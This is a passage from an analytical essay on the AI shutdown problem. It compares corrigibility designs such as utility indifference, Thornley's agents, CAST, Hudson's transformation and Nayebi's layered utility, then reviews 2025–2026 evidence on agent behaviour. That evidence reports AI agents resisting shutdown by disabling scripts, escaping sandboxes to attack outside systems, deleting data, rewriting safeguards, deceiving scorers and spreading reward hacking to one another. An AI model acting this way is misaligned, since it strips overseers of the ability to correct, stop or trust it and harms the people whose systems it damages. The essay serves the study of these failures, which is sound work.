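5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, so it is a simple case for studying why an AI would resist correction at all. The shutdown button was not intended for use on a real AI.

Penalising the AI for interfering with the button doesn't meet the second requirement. An AI that had an incentive to stay on would look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty didn't cover. Soares and his co-authors think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if people expect the search to fail. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

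Another proposal is to leave the AI unsure about its goal, so that it learns about that goal when people try to switch it off. This works if the AI is trying to do what a person wants and doesn't know what that is. But the AI may instead be unsure only about how to achieve a goal it already has. For example, an AI that wants to make people feel satisfied might wonder only whether opiates or stimulants do this better. When people object to the opiates, it may try stimulants, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

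### Compensating the AI for being switched off

Suppose the designers give the AI one score for the strawberries and another for shutting down on request. In the running example, the short plan fails in 100 of 10,000 runs, and 35 of those failures happen because someone switches the AI off. In the other 9,965 runs, it succeeds 9,900 times, or about 99.35%. If shutting down is worth less than 0.9935 of the strawberry score, the AI gains by blocking the button. If it is worth more, the AI gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The AI is indifferent only at 0.9935, and that figure changes as the work goes well or badly.

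*Utility indifference*, a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, recalculates the balance for every action a. If nobody presses the button, the AI receives its normal utility, N. If somebody does, it receives S + f(a), where S is its utility for shutting down and

f(a) = E(N | no press, a) − E(S | press, a)

The first term adds the score the AI would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The AI therefore expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any of its score to change the chance of a press. Once the button is pressed, f(a) is fixed, and the AI can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

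The guarded plan was worth an extra 0.0099, of which 0.0035 came from blocking shutdown, 0.0040 from the copies and 0.0024 from the fortress. Utility indifference removes only the 0.0035. Until the button is pressed, the AI acts exactly like an ordinary maximiser that is sure nobody will press it, so it still copies itself in case it breaks down and fortifies the plate in case a technician eats from it.

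The copies may not obey the button either. Suppose that making them obey would delay the work by a second and lower the chance of success by a millionth. If they don't obey, a press leads to a terrible outcome, and S falls from 1 to −1,000. But f(a) then rises by 1,001 to compensate, so the AI doesn't make them obey. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the saving and however large the loss. By the same reasoning, the AI wouldn't spend a moment repairing a loose wire in its own button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires a solution to meet three conditions, which are that the AI doesn't block the switch, doesn't press it, and wants to keep it.

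A stranger problem is that an AI that reasons as if nobody will press the button can raise its expected score by having the button pressed whenever things go badly. In the 2015 paper's example, the AI scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects to score 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects to score 10, because it considers only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and in those the coin always lands heads.

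A strawberry-making AI could build a device that presses the button if the cells don't match. The AI would then value the short plan at 1, which is more than the guarded plan, and would no longer need the fortress. An AI that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage whenever the strawberries failed, so that people would press it. The AI would also have reason to prevent people from pressing the button in response to good news. For example, it would have reason to stop a technician who was about to press the button because the strawberries were finished.

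Soares and his co-authors thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this problem. They expected the failure involving the copies to be harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it.

### Stopping what the AI has started

It is also hard to define shutdown for an AI in the middle of a large job. If it is constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, and taking the building down could require parts of the AI to run for days.

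Arbital therefore calls for an abort button that also stops whatever the AI has started. If the AI was building nanomachines, they have to switch off too. Arbital suggests defining a plan as *abortable* if the AI can, at any time, convert it fairly quickly into a low-impact one.

This restricts the AI long before anyone tries to stop it. It could arrange the strawberry's cells with an engineered microbe that dies without a nutrient from the laboratory, but not with one that can live in tap water. The guarded plan stops being abortable once a copy reaches a computer that the operators can't find. The definition is weak because it relies on a measure of low impact, so any flaw in the measure is also a flaw in the off switch.

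### An AI with no preference about how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a theorem about why ordinary agents resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the theorem's six conditions, most of them familiar from decision theory. An agent that meets all six will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects with one.

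Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather make two strawberries than one if both runs end on Monday, or if both end on Friday, but it has no preference between two strawberries by Friday and one by Monday. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the Monday run if someone added a second strawberry to it, whereas Thornley's agent would still have no preference.

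He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while treating the chances of different run lengths as fixed. Similarly, a person who was certain that nothing could change her chance of dying at any moment might still go to work but not wear a seat belt.

This agent gains nothing by blocking shutdown. It also gains nothing by making a copy to finish the strawberries after the agent is shut down, provided that the agent's run ends at shutdown and nothing later counts. But the fortress makes success more likely within a run of any given length, so the agent still builds it.

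*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trains such agents with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same run length. The agent earns the most reward by varying the length at random and working well whatever the length. In a follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to collect coins on small grids, where stepping on a button delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices across run lengths. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. The agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and collecting coins in the time they had.

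Thorstad thinks that making an agent neutral about how long it runs sacrifices too much performance. In his example, a game with two coins lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game holds a million coins. Similarly, if fruit takes a month to ripen and a neutral AI chooses between working for a week and working for a month, half its runs would be wasted. Operators could avoid most of that waste by setting the length themselves. Hudson worries instead that the agent's choices may depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely cases, which could hurt its performance or make it resist being stopped after all.

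The helpers an agent creates are a problem here too. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, imagines an agent that needs 99,000 keystrokes to write a helper like itself and only 55,000 to write an ordinary maximiser. Unless someone tells it otherwise, it will write the maximiser. Thornley answers that the agent won't use any resources to hide the helper, so people have a chance to notice it. Harms doesn't find this very reassuring, because a helper can do terrible damage without hiding or fighting back.

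### Correction as the only goal

Harms would drop the fifth requirement. In his proposal, CAST ("corrigibility as singular target"), the AI has no separate goal that a shutdown could frustrate. It cares only about its relationship with its *principal*, the person or group it works for, and about staying open to their correction, so strawberries matter to it only because the principal asked for them.

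An AI whose only goal is to remain correctable would reject the whole plan to guard the strawberries. Secret copies and a fortress would make the strawberries safer, but they would also make the AI harder to correct. Kosoy's complaint that corrigibility is ill-defined matters more for this design than for any other, because the AI has no other goal to guide it.

Harms hopes that training only needs to make an AI nearly corrigible, because such an AI might help people find and fix its remaining faults and so become more corrigible over time. In the discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, he said this might work without a major theoretical breakthrough, but that it depended on "a big set of ifs that I would not bet my career on". Jeremy Gillen calls the idea "a misleading gloss" in the title of a December 2025 post listed on LessWrong's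 topic page *Corrigibility*.

Another participant in the discussion objected that tests wouldn't distinguish this AI from one that had some other goal and was only acting corrigible. So Harms's design avoids the conflict between two goals only if training can produce an AI whose only goal really is corrigibility.

### Paying the AI not to refuse

Rubi Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation, from October 2025, starts with almost any goal and changes how the AI is rewarded for pursuing it. Hudson first lets the AI refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, so it gains nothing by blocking the shutdown button. Before each action, the AI predicts how well it would achieve its original goal if it took that action and refused. It immediately receives that prediction as its reward, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

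Suppose the bonus is 0.01, and locking the button away would cost the short plan 0.001 in lost time.

| What the AI does | Accepts shutdown | Refuses shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 1.0035 | 0.9935 |
| Locks the button away | 1.0025 | 0.9925 |

The AI leaves the button alone and accepts. It cares only about a reward it can receive before the action takes effect, so it also gains nothing by tampering with its own beliefs or goal.

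Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and leads to the same actions as the old one as long as nobody asks for a change. In the strawberry task, those actions include building the fortress. He also notes that the method doesn't discourage ways of preventing shutdown that don't interfere with the goal. If the button is in the same room as the plate, a wall built to protect the fruit may also keep people from reaching the button.

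An extended version lets the AI veto changes to its helpers, and to any helpers they create, and gives it the bonus for not using the veto. The AI also receives a penalty for creating helpers that aren't corrigible. This assumes someone can list the actions that create such a helper, and Hudson says researchers still need a better account of where one agent ends and another begins.

Hudson tested the basic method on two grids. In the first, the agent could disable two tiles that might switch it off, but was supposed to disable only the one that wasn't a proper shutdown command. His agent usually did so, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, the agent's goal changed if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. Giving an ordinary agent a large reward for having its goal changed also worked fairly well, but that agent often ignored ripe fruit beside it to get its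 goal changed, which the third requirement forbids. Hudson hasn't shown that the method works for language models. He also warns that an AI can do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

### Ranking obedience above strawberries

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that no single reward stream can meet all five requirements in every setting that has an off switch, a way for the AI to rewrite its reward, and disasters the reward fails to penalise. His solution, published in early 2026, splits the AI's utility into five parts, which in order of weight cover waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch as reachable as it was, telling the truth, having a low impact (a version of attainable utility preservation), and doing the task.

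Weights of 50, 40, 31, 30 and 1 would satisfy his conditions if the strawberries are worth at most 1 and the smallest breach of the low-impact rule scores −0.1. On the first part, which has a weight of 50, the AI scores +1 for waiting and −1 for going ahead, so it loses 100 points by acting without approval. The guarded plan gains it only 0.0099. The AI therefore submits its plan and waits, and it has to tell the truth about the fortress.

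A real AI would learn these parts imperfectly. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation in a single step is at most a constant times the total error, and with these weights the constant is 1.2. A total error of 0.01 would keep the chance to at most 1.2%, but 0.01 is tiny on a scale where the penalty for disobedience is 100.

His proof for longer tasks relies on a restrictive assumption, that the safety margins are larger than anything the AI could gain or lose later. With the weights in this order, that is possible only if the AI values each step less than a ninth as much as the step before. An AI that short-sighted would be poorly suited to a month-long project. The proof does cover helpers, which inherit the same five parts.

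Nayebi also considers what happens if somebody hacks the AI. No program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible. So for the strawberry task, operators might be able to verify that an AI would do nothing else for a week, but they would have no general way to verify that it would never do anything else.

### After the second strawberry

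All of these designs except Harms's keep the AI's original goal, which largely determines what the AI does once both strawberries are on the plate. Suppose the goal rewards the AI for as long as the strawberries stay there.

| Design | Until someone presses the button | When someone presses it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Guards the fruit, and may try to stop people from pressing the button because the job went well | Shuts down, but its copies may carry on |
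| Thornley's agent | Guards the fruit, but spends nothing on affecting when it is switched off | Shuts down, but a helper may carry on |
| Harms's agent | Waits for instructions, and might report a fault in the button | Shuts down and helps its principal check that nothing is still running |
| Hudson's agent | Guards the fruit | Shuts down, as do its helpers in the extended version |
| Nayebi's agent | Submits further plans and waits for approval | Shuts down, as do its helpers |

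None of these agents reliably stops by itself. Nayebi's even scores lower for switching itself off than for waiting. If the agents liked making strawberries, as Turner expects, several of them would also start on a third strawberry. If the goal instead ended at noon on Monday, a timer could press the shutdown button at 12:01.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Such an AI would press its own off button if it could reach it, so operators could keep the button out of reach until the second strawberry was on the plate. This proposal comes closest to the literal wording of the task, but the AI might find it quicker to frighten people into switching it off than to invent the biotechnology the task requires. Goldstein and Robinson think this danger is less serious than Soares and his colleagues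 do.

### Whether corrigibility goes against the grain

MIRI doubts that any such design would keep working in a very capable AI. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, parts of which *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces, MIRI argues that solving a hard problem means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles instead of giving up. An operator trying to switch the AI off is also an obstacle, and MIRI argues that the same kind of thinking would find a way around her. MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because developers would have to make an exception to the ability they were training. It expects that pushing hard for both the ability and the exception would break one or the other.

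MIRI also cites its own failure to find a solution. It ran workshops on an AI that would let people switch it between two utility functions. The mathematicians who came included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody had a really good idea. MIRI argues that if there were a natural kind of mind that accepted correction, some sign of it ought to appear in a simple model. It concedes that the world has put far less work into this problem than into string theory.

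Several people replied that the failure shows less than MIRI thinks, because the 2015 paper considered only agents that maximise expected utility. People, companies and language models often don't behave that way. One critic said that a claim as strong as MIRI's would need about 20 such papers, each with different assumptions. Defenders answered that expected utility is still the best theory of rational agents, and that a very capable AI would tend to remove its own inconsistencies so that nobody could exploit them. For example, an agent with gaps in its preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley proposes preventing this with a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down, which would let it keep its gaps.

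The later designs also weaken the argument from failure. One participant said that a known adjustment to utility indifference removes the incentive to manage the news, and wondered why MIRI still presented the puzzle as open. Hudson and Nayebi propose goals that meet the 2015 requirements under their own assumptions. Both, however, start with a reward that somebody has written down, while MIRI worries mainly about what an AI ends up wanting after training. Hudson's and Nayebi's proofs are good evidence that goals compatible with correction exist, but very little evidence that developers could give an AI such a goal.

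Thorstad questions whether a capable AI would want to resist being stopped. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but drops them when told to. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request warns the agent that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent with any respect for people's wishes would also care about the request itself. This seems right for an AI with fairly broad concerns, but an AI that values only strawberries would treat the request only as evidence that someone may be about to shut it down.

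One participant gave a more optimistic estimate, supposing that the training needed for corrigibility doubles each time the length of task that AIs can do doubles, while total training grows by half. After ten doublings, corrigibility would take up (2/1.5)¹⁰, or about 18 times, its present share of training. If that share is now 0.1%, developers could easily manage the increase. If it is 3%, corrigibility would take up more than half of all training. Nobody in the discussion knew the present share.

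Both sides cited shutdown tests on language models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) has since made such tests easier to build from recordings of agents at work. Harms agrees with MIRI that corrigibility conflicts with the drives that most goals produce. He says he doesn't know whether those drives are stronger than a nearly corrigible AI's tendency to correct itself, and he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure that they are.

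## Whether present AI agents keep to narrow instructions

People who use language models every day have reason to doubt that the strawberry problem is so hard. A model works out most of what they left unsaid, does what they asked, and waits for the next message. That seems to meet two of the task's three demands, direction and stopping, and the third, capability, is improving anyway.

### The case from instruction-following

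In March 2023 someone gave ChatGPT the strawberry task and posted the answer on a forum. The prompt described Alice, a superintelligent AI who had to make the two strawberries without disrupting society or harming anyone, and then delete herself. In ChatGPT's plan, Alice reads public databases, buys her supplies legally, grows the fruit in a small greenhouse, cleans up, erases her software and recycles her hardware. The poster doubted that the strawberries would match cell for cell, but called the answer a near-solution because they thought ChatGPT understood "disrupting society" nearly as a human would.

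The poster also ran 12 tests in which an OpenAI model had to write the commands for an AI to delete itself. The models complied in five of the six tests where the prompt described an AI that was happy to do this, and never simply complied in the six where it described an AI that objected. Their responses therefore depended mostly on the attitude described in the prompt, whereas instrumental convergence suggests that an AI would protect itself whatever its goal. The exception was ChatGPT, which refused to delete ChatGPT but supplied the commands for a person to use.

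This was weak evidence about behaviour, since the models only wrote text. The strawberry prompt had also spelled out most of what Alice must not do, so it didn't test whether ChatGPT would have thought of those limits itself. One reader compared the approach to persuading a blindfolded man that he is blind and hoping he never learns to take the blindfold off. Still, ChatGPT could recognise side effects without the definition that researchers on impact penalties had spent years looking for.

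The optimistic view has since become common, though Byrnes thinks it will fail for later AIs. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says researchers who work on language models treat the old worry about an AI that takes its orders too literally almost as a joke. They say that a model asked to help make paperclips won't wipe out humanity. Byrnes largely agrees with them about the models of the time, and finds it implausible that those models were only pretending to be nice. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI told customers they could delegate work with more confidence, partly because Astra better understood what they intended.

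The evidence that present AI systems stop when they finish a task is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot that has given its answer does nothing until someone writes again, whether or not it is inclined to stop. Developers are now moving away from this arrangement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has to decide for itself when a job is finished.

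### Misreading, cutting corners and going too far

Suppose a technician asks an agent to order sugar for the strawberry cultures, but the order would exceed the laboratory's spending limit. If the agent orders icing sugar, it has misread the request. If it records the order as placed without placing it, it has taken a shortcut. If it finds the manager's password and raises the limit, it gets the right sugar but goes beyond the request by doing something nobody had authorised.

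The strawberry argument mainly predicts that agents will go beyond the request. In the guarded plan, the AI knows exactly what a strawberry is and actually makes two. The other half of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is that training instils some goal other than the intended one. Cutting corners fits that half, because an agent that fakes its results may be pursuing a high score. Agents should misread instructions less often as they become more capable.

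Many testers use "cheating" for any way of reaching a goal that breaks the rules, whether the agent fakes a result or breaks into a computer to get a real one.

### Agents that misunderstand

Models still misread requests, especially ambiguous ones, and can also be wrong about their surroundings. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent in that position could attack a real company while doing what it thought its operators wanted.

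Misunderstanding doesn't explain every case. Anthropic reported in its assessment of Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that it represented the actions as transgressive while taking them.

According to OpenAI, misbehaviour in coding work generally comes from eagerness to finish and from assuming that anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited is allowed. The strawberry task requires the opposite assumption, that the AI may do only what the job needs. An agent that understood every word of the instruction could still fail by treating whatever the instruction doesn't mention as allowed.

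### How often agents cheat

The AI testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

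Gray Swan counts cases where an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It freed up space but went too far, deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without telling anyone.

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise, but small differences near the top mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one of the 25 scenarios and never on the others would score 0.8%, a very misleading figure for anyone whose work resembled that scenario.

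*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests in which models hack into simulated systems within set limits. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. A set-up mistake had made one test impossible, and the model taking it was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own computers. This triggered a security alert but did no damage. When AISI later asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models called them wrong less than half the time. In some of the other cases, the model may have sincerely thought the action was allowed, but sometimes a model had considered whether it would be cheating and then gone ahead.

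Telling AI agents not to cheat makes cheating much less common but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. A second prompt instructed them to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest prompt also listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

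The warnings also changed how the models cheated. They searched the web less and probed the computers running the test more. Designers who penalise an AI's guards one at a time should expect a similar shift.

Cheating can also spread from agent to agent, which is a problem for dividing the strawberry project among thousands of limited workers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejection did little to deter cheating, since 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the teammate's cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A strawberry worker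 that invented its sugar measurements could therefore lead many others to cheat, including some that would have been honest alone.

### Agents that go beyond the job

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of the reports as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, which means achieving a good score without doing the intended job. It rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and a missing database is easier to notice than a faked test, so these figures can't show how often each failure happens. They do suggest that many users have trouble with agents that do too much.

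In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents went far beyond their assigned task, a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Looking for a shortcut, they escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

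OpenAI designed a test with this incident in mind. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and added a second route to the answer, through a nearby system that the models had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In another test, models doing office work ran into a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

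OpenAI also tested the models on tasks using email, web browsers and other workplace software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but left a safe way to finish every task. In half of the tests, the model's instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
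|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, perhaps because Astra had already learned to be careful. Even with the policy, Astra made an unauthorised transaction in about one of every 23 opportunities.

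AISI's tests of Astra were less reassuring. It put the model in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects that had nothing to do with the test. For example, it invented identities and made honest contributions to win developers' trust before submitting malicious code. Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more clearly. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It also often considered that it might be in a simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it was right about that, but AISI doesn't yet know whether this is the case.

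To see what would happen in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol redo the last step of each. It counted an action as severe if a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect it and would strongly object. Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, Astra had to deploy urgent, unreviewed changes, and it rewrote the safeguard blocking them.

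One severe flag in about 1,600 tasks is a fairly good record for an office assistant. But at that rate, the century-long strawberry project, with roughly five million one-week pieces, would produce about 3,100 severe flags. The real number could easily be higher, since a week's work gives an agent many more chances to exceed its instructions than a single step does.

### Agents that someone tries to stop

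In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made this rarer in o3 but didn't eliminate it. This was a bad sign, because the prompts of 2023 had seemed to control whether a model would delete itself. But the shutdown would also have kept the models from finishing their work, so they may have treated it as an obstacle without caring about survival, and MIRI's argument doesn't require them to care about survival.

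OpenAI has a milder test of whether a newer model complies when stopped. A second model blocks an action as unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying much the same command, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but a blocked agent can still look for a safer way to finish the job or report that it couldn't. Shutdown removes both options, so an agent trying to finish has more reason to resist it.

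### How much this resembles the guarded plan

A maximiser chooses the guarded plan even though the short one nearly always works. Most of the agents in these tests broke the rules in very different circumstances, after something had blocked them or when the task was nearly impossible. On the hardest ExploitGym problems, Astra found the answer legitimately in only 1.3% of runs. A shortcut that always worked would have raised its chance of success by 98.7 percentage points, about 100 times as much as the guards do in the strawberry example. An agent that cheats on a nearly impossible task might therefore still not choose the guarded plan when the short one nearly always works.

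That is some evidence against the idea that current agents are maximisers, but it is limited because testers mostly look for misbehaviour where they expect to find it. A more direct test would give an agent an easy task and an unauthorised way to make success slightly more certain.

One of OpenAI's examples comes close to a guarded plan. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the results when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its chat, code and task systems and turned off the requirement that each action be approved. The helper might well have worked without these changes, but with them it would never get stuck waiting for a person. The Hugging Face agents found other agents to work with. Agents have therefore already gained access they didn't need, recruited help and removed oversight,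 all of which would be part of a guarded plan. OpenAI found no sign in its 54,218 tasks that either model had done such things as part of a larger misaligned plan.

### Whether the evidence carries over to more capable systems

A more capable model could do more damage each time it overreached, even if it did so no more often. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model the best-aligned it had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. If each generation seriously overreached half as often as the last but did three times as much damage each time, expected damage would still rise by 50% per generation.

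Byrnes doubts that the good behaviour itself would carry over. He argues that a language model gets its abilities mainly from learning to predict text, most of it by people, and that this directly makes it write as they do. In an example with made-up numbers, a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a certain proof before any training, a 0.1% chance after learning to predict text, and a 30% chance after all its later training. Learning to predict text has multiplied its chances by 10⁴⁷, and the later training by only 300. Since people who are nice in writing aren't usually plotting something, he reasons, a model that gets its behaviour from them usually isn't either.

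Byrnes expects AGI to work more like a brain, which doesn't imitate automatically. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has a reason to join only if he wants some. Most people also want to fit in and care how Ahmed feels, and Byrnes thinks these are innate drives that an AI would lack. It would get its goals from its rewards and treat everything people do as information. It would seem nice only while that was useful. Designers could avoid this by making kindness rewarding in itself, but Byrnes, who works on this problem, says nobody knows how to write the code.

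Byrnes thinks language models could drift the same way. Developers train them on people's ratings, which weeds out rude and incoherent behaviour. But raters can't tell sincere niceness from niceness that would end at the first good opportunity, so if the sincere kind was ten times as common before this training, it still is afterwards. Developers then train the models on problems with checkable answers, which rewards whatever works. Byrnes suspects this makes the insincere kind more common, and points to users' reports that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

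The best reply is that later models haven't steadily got worse. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them. Astra is more capable than Sol and did better in nearly all of OpenAI's comparisons. OpenAI credits changes throughout Astra's training, from the text the model first learns from to the way OpenAI later grades its behaviour. Byrnes had left open whether developers could make a model more competent without making it less trustworthy, and OpenAI seems to have done so between Sol and Astra.

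Some of the improvement could come from Astra's ability to recognise a test. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned this, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so the improvement is probably real unless Astra often recognised tests without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed this awareness in half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence in either direction.

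The reply also applies only to language models. If Byrnes is right about how AGI will work, the good record of Astra or Claude is almost no evidence about AGI. It is real evidence about a successor that developers train much as they trained Astra, because a model that respects spending limits and access errors has learned something the strawberry task requires. But these agents could not have made the strawberries, so none has had to choose between the short plan and the guarded one.
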